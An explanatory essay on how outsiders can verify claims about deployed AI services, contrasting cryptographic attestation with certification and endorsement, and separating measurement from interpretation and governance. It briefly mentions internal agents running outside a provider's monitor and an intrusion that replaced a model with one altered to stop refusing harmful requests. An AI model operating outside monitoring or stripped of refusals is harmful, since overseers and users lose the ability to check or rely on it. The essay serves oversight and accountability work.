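# Independently verifiable evidence about deployed AI systems, and how it differs from certification

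## What can outsiders not see about a deployed AI system?

Most people and companies that use a large AI model use it as a service. Their software sends text over the internet to another company's servers, which run the model and return its answer. The provider is the company that runs the service and makes claims about it. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, safeguards, serving software, logging and data handling, in the form users access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses a similarly broad definition, counting compilers and user interface design as parts of an AI system, along with data, code and weights.

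Providers make many claims about deployed AI systems, such as which model is running, that requests are not stored, and how the system did on safety tests. A claim is any statement about a deployed system that could be true or false, and evidence is anything that someone other than the claimant can examine and that bears on whether the claim is true. By default, users get very little evidence. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that even a hosted model's name is only a claim, with no cryptographic proof behind it. An outside body can judge a system or an organisation against stated requirements and issue a certificate, but the certificate does not by itself give users the evidence.

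### One request, there and back

A law firm might use software that sends a contract to a named model to summarize. The firm buys access through a reseller, perhaps because the reseller is cheaper or the model's developer does not sell in the firm's country.

Along with the contract, the customer's software sends a model name, instructions, permissions for any tools the model may call, and generation settings, as *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes. Encryption protects all this only until it reaches the reseller, which decrypts the request, chooses an upstream service and opens a second encrypted connection to it. Before forwarding the request, the reseller can read everything, rewrite the instructions or pick a different model. Some changes are ordinary business, such as converting formats or falling back to another model with the customer's consent. But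 the customer usually cannot see what the reseller forwards, and so cannot tell an ordinary change from a dishonest one. If the request passes through several resellers, the customer cannot tell from a faulty answer which of them caused the fault. Some services close this particular gap. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes designs in which the reseller passes on a prompt it cannot read, and only the software inside a protected machine can decrypt it.

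Sometimes customers do not know who the provider is. On August 20, 2026, an anonymous operator began offering a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a platform that resells access to many providers' models. According to *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), users tried roughly 300 times to get the model to identify itself and never got a credible answer. Data retention rules differ between providers, so these users could not know what the operator would do with their prompts.

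The most important thing outsiders cannot see at the provider's end is the set of weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but that does not show which weights a particular server has loaded. Customers also cannot see the numerical precision, the number of bits the server uses for each weight. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a provider might change the weights or precision to save money. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes of expensive memory at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits. Switching to the 70-billion-weight version saves far more. Serving a different or altered model from the advertised one is called model substitution. It is not always fraud; for example, a provider may reroute requests because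 the right model is overloaded.

The law firm also cannot inspect what surrounds the weights. The provider usually puts its own instructions ahead of the customer's text. Filters may block a request before it reaches the model, or redact the answer afterwards. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving how a provider computed an answer, also lists the sampling rule (how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities), any content the provider injects, and reasoning text that the model generates but the user never receives. The proposal treats some of this secrecy as legitimate. Providers of closed models do not want to reveal the weights, or even the number of layers, so most would not agree to publish everything.

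The answer then passes back through the reseller, which can edit it. The reseller also controls the model name and the count of tokens, the word fragments by which services bill, that accompany the answer. When Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to resellers and to the official services, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count. Customers cannot tell from what they receive whether a reseller added hidden instructions or inflated the count.

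The reseller, the provider and any company either of them passed the contract to may still have copies. A stored copy leaves no trace in the answer, so it is very hard for a customer to check zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store requests and answers after processing them. In November 2026, Moore reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that providers had ignored ZDR settings, and OpenRouter announced the removal of 125 endpoints from its ZDR list in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

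### Six kinds of claim

The things an outsider may want to check fall into six kinds. The examples are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | "This endpoint serves Llama-3.1-405B." | One request in ten goes to the 70B model. |
| Configuration | "We run it at 16 bits and add no instructions." | The server runs at 8 bits, or a hidden instruction favours one brand. |
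| Safeguards in force | "A filter screens every request." | The filter lets requests through when traffic is heavy. |
| Data handling | "We do not store requests." | A debugging log keeps them for a month. |
| Link between a published test and the live system | "The model in our safety report is the one you are using." | The provider has updated the model since the test. |
| The provider's internal monitoring | "We monitor every AI agent that works inside our company." | One team's agents run outside the monitor. |

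Evidence for one kind of claim often does not support another. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open models, reported in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* that an intruder had replaced a deployment of that model with a copy modified to stop it refusing harmful requests. The serving configuration and the scores on two capability benchmarks stayed the same, so a customer who tested the model's abilities would not have noticed the change. Refusals fell from 98 of 100 harmful prompts to 1 on one benchmark, from 304 of 313 to 2 on another, and from 198 of 240 to none on a third. For about 53 hours, the claim about configuration was largely true, but the claim about which model was running was false, and any published safety result for the original model was no evidence about the model answering customers.

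The link between test and live system matters to researchers as well as customers. If a service has substituted a different model, a scientist who runs a benchmark through it publishes a result about the wrong model. This is a current concern because an audit summarised in *AEX* (Guan, 2026) found 17 unofficial services used in 187 research papers.

A customer's requests reach the model, the filters and the logs, but not the internal monitoring system a provider uses to watch its own agents, so the customer cannot probe that system.

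### Who checks, and with what tools

The remaining two roles are the verifier, which examines the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim, and the relying party, which acts on the verifier's result. Both terms come from computer security. *RFC 9334*, published by the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, gives the example of a bank whose system does not do business with another machine until it has confirmed that the machine is in a good state. For an AI service, the relying party might be a hospital deciding whether to send patient notes, and the verifier a testing laboratory it has hired. One party can fill both roles, for example if the hospital checks the evidence with its own software.

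Verifiers lean on four cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who has the hash of a model's weights can later recognise those weights or detect a change to even one number.

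A digital signature shows who issued a statement. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If a provider signs the sentence "we answered request 2cf24dba with answer 185f8db3" and a reseller then alters the answer, the altered answer's hash won't match the one in the signed sentence, and the customer's check fails.

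A commitment fixes a value now so that its owner can reveal it later and show that it hasn't changed. Suppose an auditor wants to show that it did not adjust its test questions after seeing the answers. It publishes a hash of the question list on Monday and the list itself a month later, and anyone can check that the two match. A hash alone doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess. If the auditor commits to the single word "pass" or "fail", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. The auditor therefore adds a long random string before hashing, and reveals the string along with the word. Providers can use commitments too. In *FlashProve-Next*, the published model identifier is a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule. The provider would then prove that an answer fits the committed values while keeping them secret.

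A nonce is a fresh random number that stops anyone from reusing an old signed statement. Without one, a provider could serve the right model on Monday, keep the signed statement, switch models on Tuesday and send Monday's statement again. A customer can prevent this by sending a new nonce each time and accepting only signed statements that contain it.

Guan combines all four in a proposed add-on for existing AI services. The customer's software puts the request into a standard form, because two copies that differ only in spacing would otherwise have different hashes. It adds a nonce and hashes the result. The provider hashes the answer and signs the two hashes together. Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and for these the scheme builds a chain:

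chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i)

H_i is the hash of piece i together with its number, ‖ joins two values end to end, and the chain starts from the hash of the request. If a middleman drops, inserts or reorders a piece, the final value changes. According to the proposal, a valid signature ties the answer to the request, but does not prove which weights produced the answer or that there were no hidden instructions.

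### Authentic and false

A valid signature establishes that someone with the private key signed exactly those words, but it doesn't establish that the statement is true. The simplest failure is a signer who lies. Guan concedes that no scheme of this type avoids this problem, since a malicious issuer's signature proves only that the issuer signed.

Even an honest company can sign a false statement. If Prime Intellect had signed every answer in November with the statement "deepseek-v4.1-flash produced this", the signatures would have remained valid throughout the intrusion, but the statement would have been false on the affected deployment without anyone at the company lying. (The company's notice mentions no such signatures.) A signed hash of the weights in memory would have been better evidence, because the modified weights have a different hash. But that evidence depends on the software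 that computes the hash, and an intruder who controls the server may control that software too.

A signed record can be accurate and still mislead. On May 11, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 widely used software packages, each with a valid signed record of how it was built. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets rules for such records, the attackers got their own code running inside the legitimate build process, took a login credential from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages. The records correctly named the builder, the source repository and the build procedure, but this did not show that the packages were safe. One warning sign was that both build runs that released the malicious packages had ended in failure. The records did not include this, and the standard checking tools do not look at it.

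### What "independently verifiable" requires

Reuel and colleagues define verification as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about AI systems. Independent verification is narrower because it excludes developers checking their own claims. Evidence is independently verifiable when someone other than the claimant can repeat the check and whoever presents the evidence states what the checker must still trust.

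Rebuilding software is an example of a repeatable check. Outside parties build the same public source code on their own machines and compare the result with the official package. If the build process is reproducible, a package that has been tampered with will not match. The comparison does not depend on the original build machine, though it still depends on the source code being sound.

The second condition is there because no check removes the need for trust altogether. SLSA's stricter rules, by its own account, move trust from individual developers to whoever controls the shared build procedure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof chips that would let rival states verify claims about each other's AI work, but even these would require all sides to be satisfied with the supply chain that makes them. IETF's *RATS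 Arch & Terms* (2020), an early draft of the internet standard, distinguishes trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. A list of what the relying party must still trust lets it make that choice knowingly.

The token counts from Wu and colleagues do well by this standard. Anyone with ordinary accounts at a reseller and at the official service can send the same requests to both and compare the counts. The researchers also state their assumption that nobody has compromised the customer's computer, the official accounts or the encrypted connections. Prime Intellect's notice reports that the company examined the disks and memory of every machine involved and found no evidence that the intruder had recorded any prompts. That may well be right, and the investigation sounds thorough, but customers cannot repeat the check because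 only Prime Intellect has the disks.

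## Is attestation the same as certification or endorsement?

The answer depends on the field. International standards bodies treat certification as one kind of attestation. Computer security engineers use "attestation" to mean a machine's signed report about its own state, which is not certification. Accountants use it to mean examining something another party is responsible for and reporting on it. The online glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes one definition of attestation about a digital signature over values stored in hardware and another taken from the international standard.

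"Endorsement" also has two meanings. It ordinarily means a recommendation or approval, but in computer security it usually means a signed statement in which a chip maker vouches for its own hardware.

A provider that advertises an "attested" AI service might mean that its servers sign a report of the software they loaded, that it has declared its own compliance with a standard, or that an accounting firm has examined its controls. A customer would need to check different things in each case.

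### What the standards bodies mean

ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are fulfilled. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, for example in a regulation or technical specification, and it can be quite general. The thing assessed can be a product, service, organisation, person or even a single claim.

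Before the statement is made, someone collects information, for example by testing or auditing. Someone then reviews whether that work was suitable and adequate, and decides whether it shows that the requirements are met. A test result alone is therefore not an attestation in this sense. If a laboratory finds that a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, there is nothing to attest until someone has stated how many refusals are enough and decided that the model meets that number.

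ISO/IEC sorts these activities by who carries them out. The first party is the provider of the thing being assessed, and this includes a consultant who works for the provider and under its control. A second party has a user's interest in the thing. Second parties include customers, consumer groups and the regulators that enforce product laws. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and the definition includes nothing about who pays.

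An AI provider's statement that its own service meets standard S is a declaration. The same statement from a third party is certification, so "self-certification" is a contradiction in these terms, although companies use the phrase. A hospital that checks the service before buying it and records that it meets S has made a second-party attestation, for which the standard that defines these terms has no special name. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a body which tests or certifies others is competent, impartial and consistent in that work.

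Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), though many certification bodies seek it to show that someone has confirmed their competence. A certificate can therefore come from a company that no accreditation body has examined. (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, ceased operations on January 1, 2026, and its old website now directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.)

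According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity is meant to convey assurance, but that assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees." If a certified AI service leaks a law firm's contract, the certificate alone does not entitle the firm to compensation. That entitlement would have to come from a law or the firm's contract with the provider. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an online technical dictionary entry that follows the standard's 2004 edition, already had this caveat in almost the same words.

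### What computer security engineers mean

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a common vocabulary for machines that report on themselves. The document is informational and sets no standard that a machine must meet to pass. Its introduction refers to systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'" and leaves each user to decide what counts as good.

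The attester is the system under examination, typically a device. It produces evidence about itself, such as its configuration or the hashes of its software. The verifier appraises this evidence, often by comparing it with reference values, such as the expected hashes of approved software. The verifier then issues an attestation result for the relying party to act on.

The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy, so they can reach different conclusions. A verifier might confirm that a server runs version 4 of some approved software, and a hospital might still refuse to use the server because it requires version 5. Someone also has to act on the result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security hardware, warns that attestations have no effect on security if a verifier merely logs them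 where nobody looks.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways a result can reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. An AI provider could then show one result to many customers. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers. A hospital could then send the evidence to a verifier it had picked itself.

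Evidence and attestation results help show whether a machine is trustworthy, but only the relying party can decide whether to trust it. The relying party may have good reasons to refuse a machine that passed every check. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. A customer can also trust a server that has offered no evidence, as most users of AI services do every day.

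An endorsement, in this technical sense, is a secure statement in which an endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for an attester's capabilities, such as collecting and signing information about its software. The verifier needs this because a signature shows only that the signer holds a particular key, which could be inside a genuine security chip or on an attacker's laptop. The manufacturer therefore signs a certificate for a public key whose private counterpart exists only inside the chip. A verifier that has stored the manufacturer's public key can then recognise any chip the manufacturer has vouched for.

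That convenience creates a risk, because the verifier accepts every such chip, including those in buildings where an attacker can tamper with them. A cautious verifier can instead store the keys of individual machines, or the machines' owner can act as endorser and vouch only for its own machines. Either way, the endorser does not vouch for the service that runs on the hardware. A chip maker's endorsement is equally valid whether the server hosts a careful medical assistant or a scam, and the chip maker may not know which.

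The standards bodies use "endorsement" in its everyday sense. The foreword to ISO/IEC's vocabulary includes a notice that any trade name in the document is given for the reader's convenience and "does not constitute an endorsement."

### What accountants mean

In the United States, accountants perform attest or attestation engagements. Under *AT Section 101*, a standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of public companies, a certified public accountant reports on subject matter, or on an assertion about it, for which another party is responsible. The subject can be non-financial, such as a system, a process or an organisation's behaviour, so an AI provider's assertion that it deletes requests within 30 days could qualify. SOC 2 reports, which many cloud companies show their customers, are a product of this work.

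The accountant must be independent and must judge the subject against suitable criteria, meaning ones that are objective, measurable, complete and relevant. The client or the responsible party chooses the criteria, and one subject may have several suitable sets. The PCAOB standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by how many customers bought again within three months. Both companies could receive a favourable report while treating their customers quite differently, so the criteria matter to a reader at least as much as the accountant's signature.

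Not every engagement ends in an opinion. CAMICO's *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements*, from an insurer of accounting firms, distinguishes three types:

- In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance and gives an opinion on whether the subject matter meets the criteria, or whether the assertion is fairly stated.
- In a review, the accountant obtains only limited assurance, and states a conclusion about whether the subject matter or the assertion needs any material change.
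- In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specific steps and reports the findings, with no opinion or conclusion. The parties who agreed on the steps are responsible for whether those steps were enough.

The last type is easy to oversell. If a provider and its customer ask an accountant to search 40 servers for stored requests, the report will list what the accountant found on those servers, but it will not conclude whether the provider keeps its promise not to store requests. GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, which apply to US government audits, advise auditors to explain such limits to whoever commissions the work, who may need a different type of engagement. Under the PCAOB standard, an accountant hired only to help an organisation improve its privacy controls should not then issue a report vouching for them.

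Accountants and engineers also use "attester" for opposite parties. In the PCAOB standard, the attester is the accountant, who should never act as the party responsible for the subject matter. In RFC 9334, the attester is the machine whose state is being checked, and the accountant's nearest counterpart is the verifier. A contract that requires "a signed statement from the attester" could therefore mean a statement from either the examiner or the thing being examined.

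### Three statements about one service

Below, "attestation" on its own means a signed statement of a specific fact about a system that others can check. "Conformity attestation" means attestation as standards bodies use the term, and "certification" means conformity attestation by a third party. The table compares an attestation, a certificate and an ordinary endorsement for the same imaginary AI service.

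| | "This server loaded the file with this hash." | "This service meets standard S." | "We recommend this service." |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is asserted? | One fact about one machine | That the service fulfils a set of requirements | That other people would do well to use it |
| By whom? | A security chip in the server, with a key its maker has vouched for | A certification body independent of the provider | Anyone who likes the service |
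| Against what requirement? | None in the statement itself | Standard S | None that the speaker has to disclose |
| Who exercises judgement? | Whoever chooses the acceptable hashes, and whoever decides to rely on the result | The certification body, then the customer | The person recommending it, then the customer |
| How long does it hold? | It describes the moment at which the chip recorded the hash | Until it expires or the body suspends or withdraws it | As long as the speaker stands by it |
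| How does someone withdraw it? | Verifiers stop accepting the hash or the key | The certification body revokes it | The speaker retracts it |

The chip's statement doesn't depend on the file meeting any requirement, so it can be true of a file that nobody should want to use. In the Prime Intellect intrusion, a signed hash of the altered model could have been correct, and only a customer who compared it with the original model's hash would have noticed the change. The Trusted Computing Group similarly says that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the code. The certificate doesn't necessarily show which model is running. If standard S has no rule about which weights a provider serves, the service can meet S while running a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

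Certification and attestation involve judgement at different points. A certification body has to decide whether an auditor examined enough, or whether a vaguely worded requirement covers an unusual case, and two competent bodies might disagree. Attestation doesn't require the chip to make such judgements. People use their judgement beforehand, when they put a hash on the list of acceptable ones, and the relying party uses its own afterwards. Keeping judgement out of the signed statement makes the statement easier to check, but someone still has to decide whether the file is any good.

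Attestations also go out of date much faster. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so freshness checks can only limit the evidence's age to what the relying party will accept. A bank might insist on evidence less than a minute old, where a hobbyist would accept last week's. Certificates commonly last much longer, and the certification body maintains their validity through surveillance, which ISO/IEC defines as systematically repeating the assessment activities. If a provider swaps its model the day after an audit, the certificate stays in force at least until the body finds out, whereas a fresh attestation that covers the weights would contain a different hash straight away. But an auditor can discover practices that wouldn't change any hash, such as employees routinely copying customers' requests into a spreadsheet.

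Withdrawal also works differently. A certification body can suspend a certificate, for all or part of what it covers, or revoke it. The usual reason is that the service no longer meets the requirements, but ISO/IEC also allows suspension because the client asked for it or because the body has temporarily stopped doing that type of assessment, so a suspended certificate doesn't prove that something went wrong. An attestation that a server loaded a file at 10:02 on Tuesday needs no such procedure, because if it was true, it remains true. When researchers discover a flaw in the file, verifiers remove its hash from their lists and reject new evidence that contains it. A leaked signing key is worse because anyone who holds it can forge evidence, so even old statements become doubtful unless an independent record shows when the chip signed them.

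Attestation and certification work well together. Suppose a certification body finds that version 7 of a provider's serving software meets a privacy standard, and a server attests that it is running version 7. A customer can then conclude that this server runs software that meets the standard, which neither statement would support alone. The Trusted Computing Group proposes such an arrangement, in which a vendor undergoes one vetted audit that all cloud customers can rely on. It also suggests publishing the deployed software for anyone to inspect, with a public log that would stop an operator from secretly running a malicious version and hiding it afterwards. The group admits that the log does not guarantee that anybody reads the software.

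### How far the distinction holds

The chip's statement is not certification, because it involves no requirement and no decision. Conformity attestation is a broader category that includes every certificate. It also includes a provider's declaration about its own service, which is not a certificate.

The verifier's result is harder to classify. Suppose an independent laboratory runs the verifier under a policy of accepting only software that meets a published specification. The laboratory appraises a server's evidence, concludes that the server satisfies the policy and signs a result saying so. This includes nearly every element of ISO/IEC's definition of certification: a third party, a stated requirement, a conclusion and a statement. The definition does not require that a human reach the conclusion or that the statement last for years. The result may still lack the review, in which someone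 considers whether the checks were adequate, because an automated verifier only applies its policy. One could answer that people did this review when they wrote the policy, and the standard does not clearly rule this out.

So it seems more useful to separate evidence from verdicts than machines from people. Any verifier can appraise the server's signed hash as evidence, but a customer who sees only the laboratory's verdict is relying on the laboratory, much as the holder of a paper certificate relies on its issuer.

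### Evaluators who say they do not approve models

Outside organisations now test many leading AI models. Two of the best-known evaluators have said in writing that such a test is not a seal of approval.

The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024) stated that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It gives companies feedback without warranty of accuracy, does not take responsibility for their decisions to release a model, and describes itself as a secondary check and not a regulator. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from fully repeating the institute's work.

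The AI Security Institute explained its reluctance in a later post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name in February 2025. The post describes the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. An evaluation gives a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable. The institute still thinks evaluations can independently verify what companies say about their models' capabilities and safety. It offers evidence about particular claims but declines to give an overall verdict.

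METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, bases its disclaimers more on its working arrangements with the companies. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to describe it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the companies' deployment decisions. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 work, which METR quotes, confirms that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released.

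In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This time it had access to the final version of the model, the model's raw reasoning and a version called "railfree". But METR again worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood informally that the staff were checking only for confidential information, and it reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

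The same post includes a judgment that resembles a certificate but falls short of certification as ISO/IEC defines it. METR, an outside body, assessed a model against a stated criterion and concluded that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. But METR reported a belief, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend in AI progress, and did not state that anyone had demonstrated that the model was below the threshold. METR also needed OpenAI's permission to publish, so in that respect at least it was not free from the developer's control.

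## How do measurement, interpretation, governance, attestation and public communication differ?

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol combined test scores, a judgement about what they meant and wording that OpenAI had to approve. Someone deciding how far to trust such a report needs to assess each part separately, because the scores could be right but the judgement wrong, or both could be right but the published wording misleading. It helps to distinguish measurement, interpretation, governance, attestation and public communication.

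| Activity | Question it answers | Who usually does it | What it produces | How it typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | What happened when someone ran this test? | Testers inside or outside the provider | A result, with its uncertainty | The grader mislabels answers, or nobody reports the uncertainty |
| Interpretation | What does the result tell us beyond the test? | Researchers and experts in the relevant risk | An argument from the result to a wider conclusion | The conclusion covers far more than the test did |
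| Governance | What should we do about it? | Providers, regulators and customers | A decision, ideally with reasons | The rule is too vague for anyone to check whether the decision followed it |
| Attestation | Which system was this, when, and in what configuration? | Providers and auditors, often with a security chip | A signed record that others can check | The record leaves out a part that mattered, such as a filter |
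| Public communication | What should readers know? | Press offices, journalists, testers | A sentence, label or chart | The headline survives and the conditions drop out |

No single standard distinguishes measurement, interpretation, governance, attestation and public communication, so the distinctions come from several sources. ISO/IEC's vocabulary covers only conformity assessment, and ISO/IEC does not define the boundary between that field and neighbouring ones such as metrology, the science of measurement.

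*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) defines measurement as assigning a value to a property of a system, and evaluation as interpreting that value in context. Government testing bodies make the same distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which explains how to run automated tests but treats interpreting the results as out of scope.

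*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) separates findings from decisions by distinguishing descriptive claims (the model scored X) from normative ones (the model is safe enough). A number counts as normative once a paper uses it to support a deployment decision or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, now under revision, also lists measuring risks and managing them as separate responsibilities. The boundary around attestation comes from RFC 9334, which separates evidence, appraisal and decision. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) distinguishes a measurement from the public statement that a company bases on it.

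### One test carried through all five

Suppose an outside group sends 1,000 harmful requests to a live assistant, once each, and the assistant answers 30 of them. The measured rate is 3.0%. Another 1,000 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different count, so the group should also report a range. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval. For a proportion p from n trials, with z = 1.96, its limits are

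(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which here gives about 2.1% to 4.3%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), gives 1.9% to 4.1%, but it fails for very rare events. If the assistant had answered no requests at all, the simple formula would give a range of exactly zero, while the Wilson interval would still reach 0.4%.

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, wants almost all evaluations to include intervals that show how uncertain their scores are. In an example from its *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

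The interval only covers random variation in sampling. If the group wrote 50 requests and reworded each one 20 times, the results provide less information than 1,000 unrelated requests would, so the true uncertainty is larger. The interval also doesn't account for grading mistakes. If another AI model sorts the replies into answers and refusals, and wrongly labels 1% of the refusals as answers, about ten of the 30 "answers" would be refusals. The International Network therefore recommends checking automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns more generally that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions or produce inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

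Interpretation starts with whether the 1,000 requests represent real misuse. If the group copied them from a public list that providers already train against, real attackers would probably do better. The 30 answers may also be concentrated in one area. If 60 of the requests were about poisons and all 30 answers were to those requests, the assistant answered half of them, which the 3.0% average doesn't show. The group also sent each request only once, while a real attacker could keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would get at least one answer about 95% of the time. Real requests vary in difficulty, so that figure is only an illustration, but readers need to know whether a report gives the success rate for a single attempt or for repeated attempts.

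Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which can be observed directly, from a construct, an abstract quality such as trustworthiness. "The assistant answered 3% of the requests on this list" is about a criterion and needs little further argument. "The assistant is safe" is about a construct and needs much more evidence, because it goes far beyond what the group tested. A narrow test can still support a narrower claim.

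People who agree on all of this may still make different governance decisions. A tutoring service for children might suspend the assistant, while a company that serves vetted security researchers might keep it. The decision also depends on facts that the test did not cover, such as how many harmless requests a stricter filter would block. The *Measure* section of NIST's framework tells organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, so that people don't assume those risks are absent.

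It also helps if the decision-maker sets a rule in advance. If the rule were a written limit of 2%, anyone could see that the assistant was over it, since even the bottom of the interval is above 2%. Nobody could tell whether the assistant met a promise to "keep harmful answers low", and real promises are often closer to that kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict the companies' decisions or to tell whether they had kept their word.

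Attestation establishes which system gave the 30 answers, when, and in what configuration. A signed record might include hashes of the requests, answers and weights, along with the filter settings and the time. Without such a record, the provider can say that the answers came from an outdated version, and readers cannot check whether that is true. Although attestation comes fourth in the table, the group has to arrange it before testing starts, because a server cannot later sign a fresh report of its state during the test.

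Finally, someone decides how to describe the result to the public. "The assistant refuses 97% of harmful requests" and "The assistant gave harmful help 30 times" are both accurate, but the provider would probably prefer the first. Both leave out who wrote the requests and the fact that the group tried each one only once.

### What breaks when two activities merge

The most familiar mistake is to read a score as a safety verdict, so that "refused 97% of these requests" becomes "97% safe". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. "97% safe" has the same problem, because it is a claim about safety in general, based on one attempt at each request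 on one list.

Comparisons between assistants are just as easy to misread. An assistant that answers only 1% of the same requests might be safer, or its developer might have trained it on those requests. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines the success rates of attacks on AI models, using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement.

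A second mistake is to treat an authentic record as a good result. A provider could send its own assistant 1,000 crude requests that nearly any model would refuse, and sign the whole exchange. The signatures would be valid and the record accurate, but the test would be easy. If the provider then put a "verified" badge next to the score, many readers would take it as an endorsement of the assistant. The reverse mistake is to dismiss a worrying result because nobody signed the record. A missing signature leaves doubt about which system gave the answers, but it is not evidence that the system behaves well.

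People also mistake a decision to release a model for a finding about it. A provider might release the assistant despite the 3.0% because it thinks the benefits are worth the risk, and a newspaper might then report that testing found the assistant safe.

Samadi describes a document about Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its ability to help with biological weapons. The model scored above the threshold on all three tests for ASL-3, the company's safety level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training. It stayed below a threshold for the next level, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. The process was automated, with no trials on human participants and no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to provoke dangerous behaviour). A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then determined that ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate.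 This was a decision about safeguards, and reading it as a finding that the model posed no biological danger would nearly reverse its meaning, since the model had scored above the ASL-3 thresholds.

### How results turn into public claims

Samadi's main example is the persuasion section of OpenAI's GPT-4o System Card, a safety document from August 2024. The section opens with the label "Persuasion Score: Medium". OpenAI then explains that the model only "marginally" crossed from low to medium risk, and only for text; it rated the voice mode low. The model's text was not more persuasive than professional human writing overall, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. In a separate study with more than 3,800 participants, AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and AI conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later the measured effects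 were close to zero. A careful reader can work out from the document how OpenAI reached "Medium", but Samadi expects the label to spread more widely than the word "marginally", which seems right.

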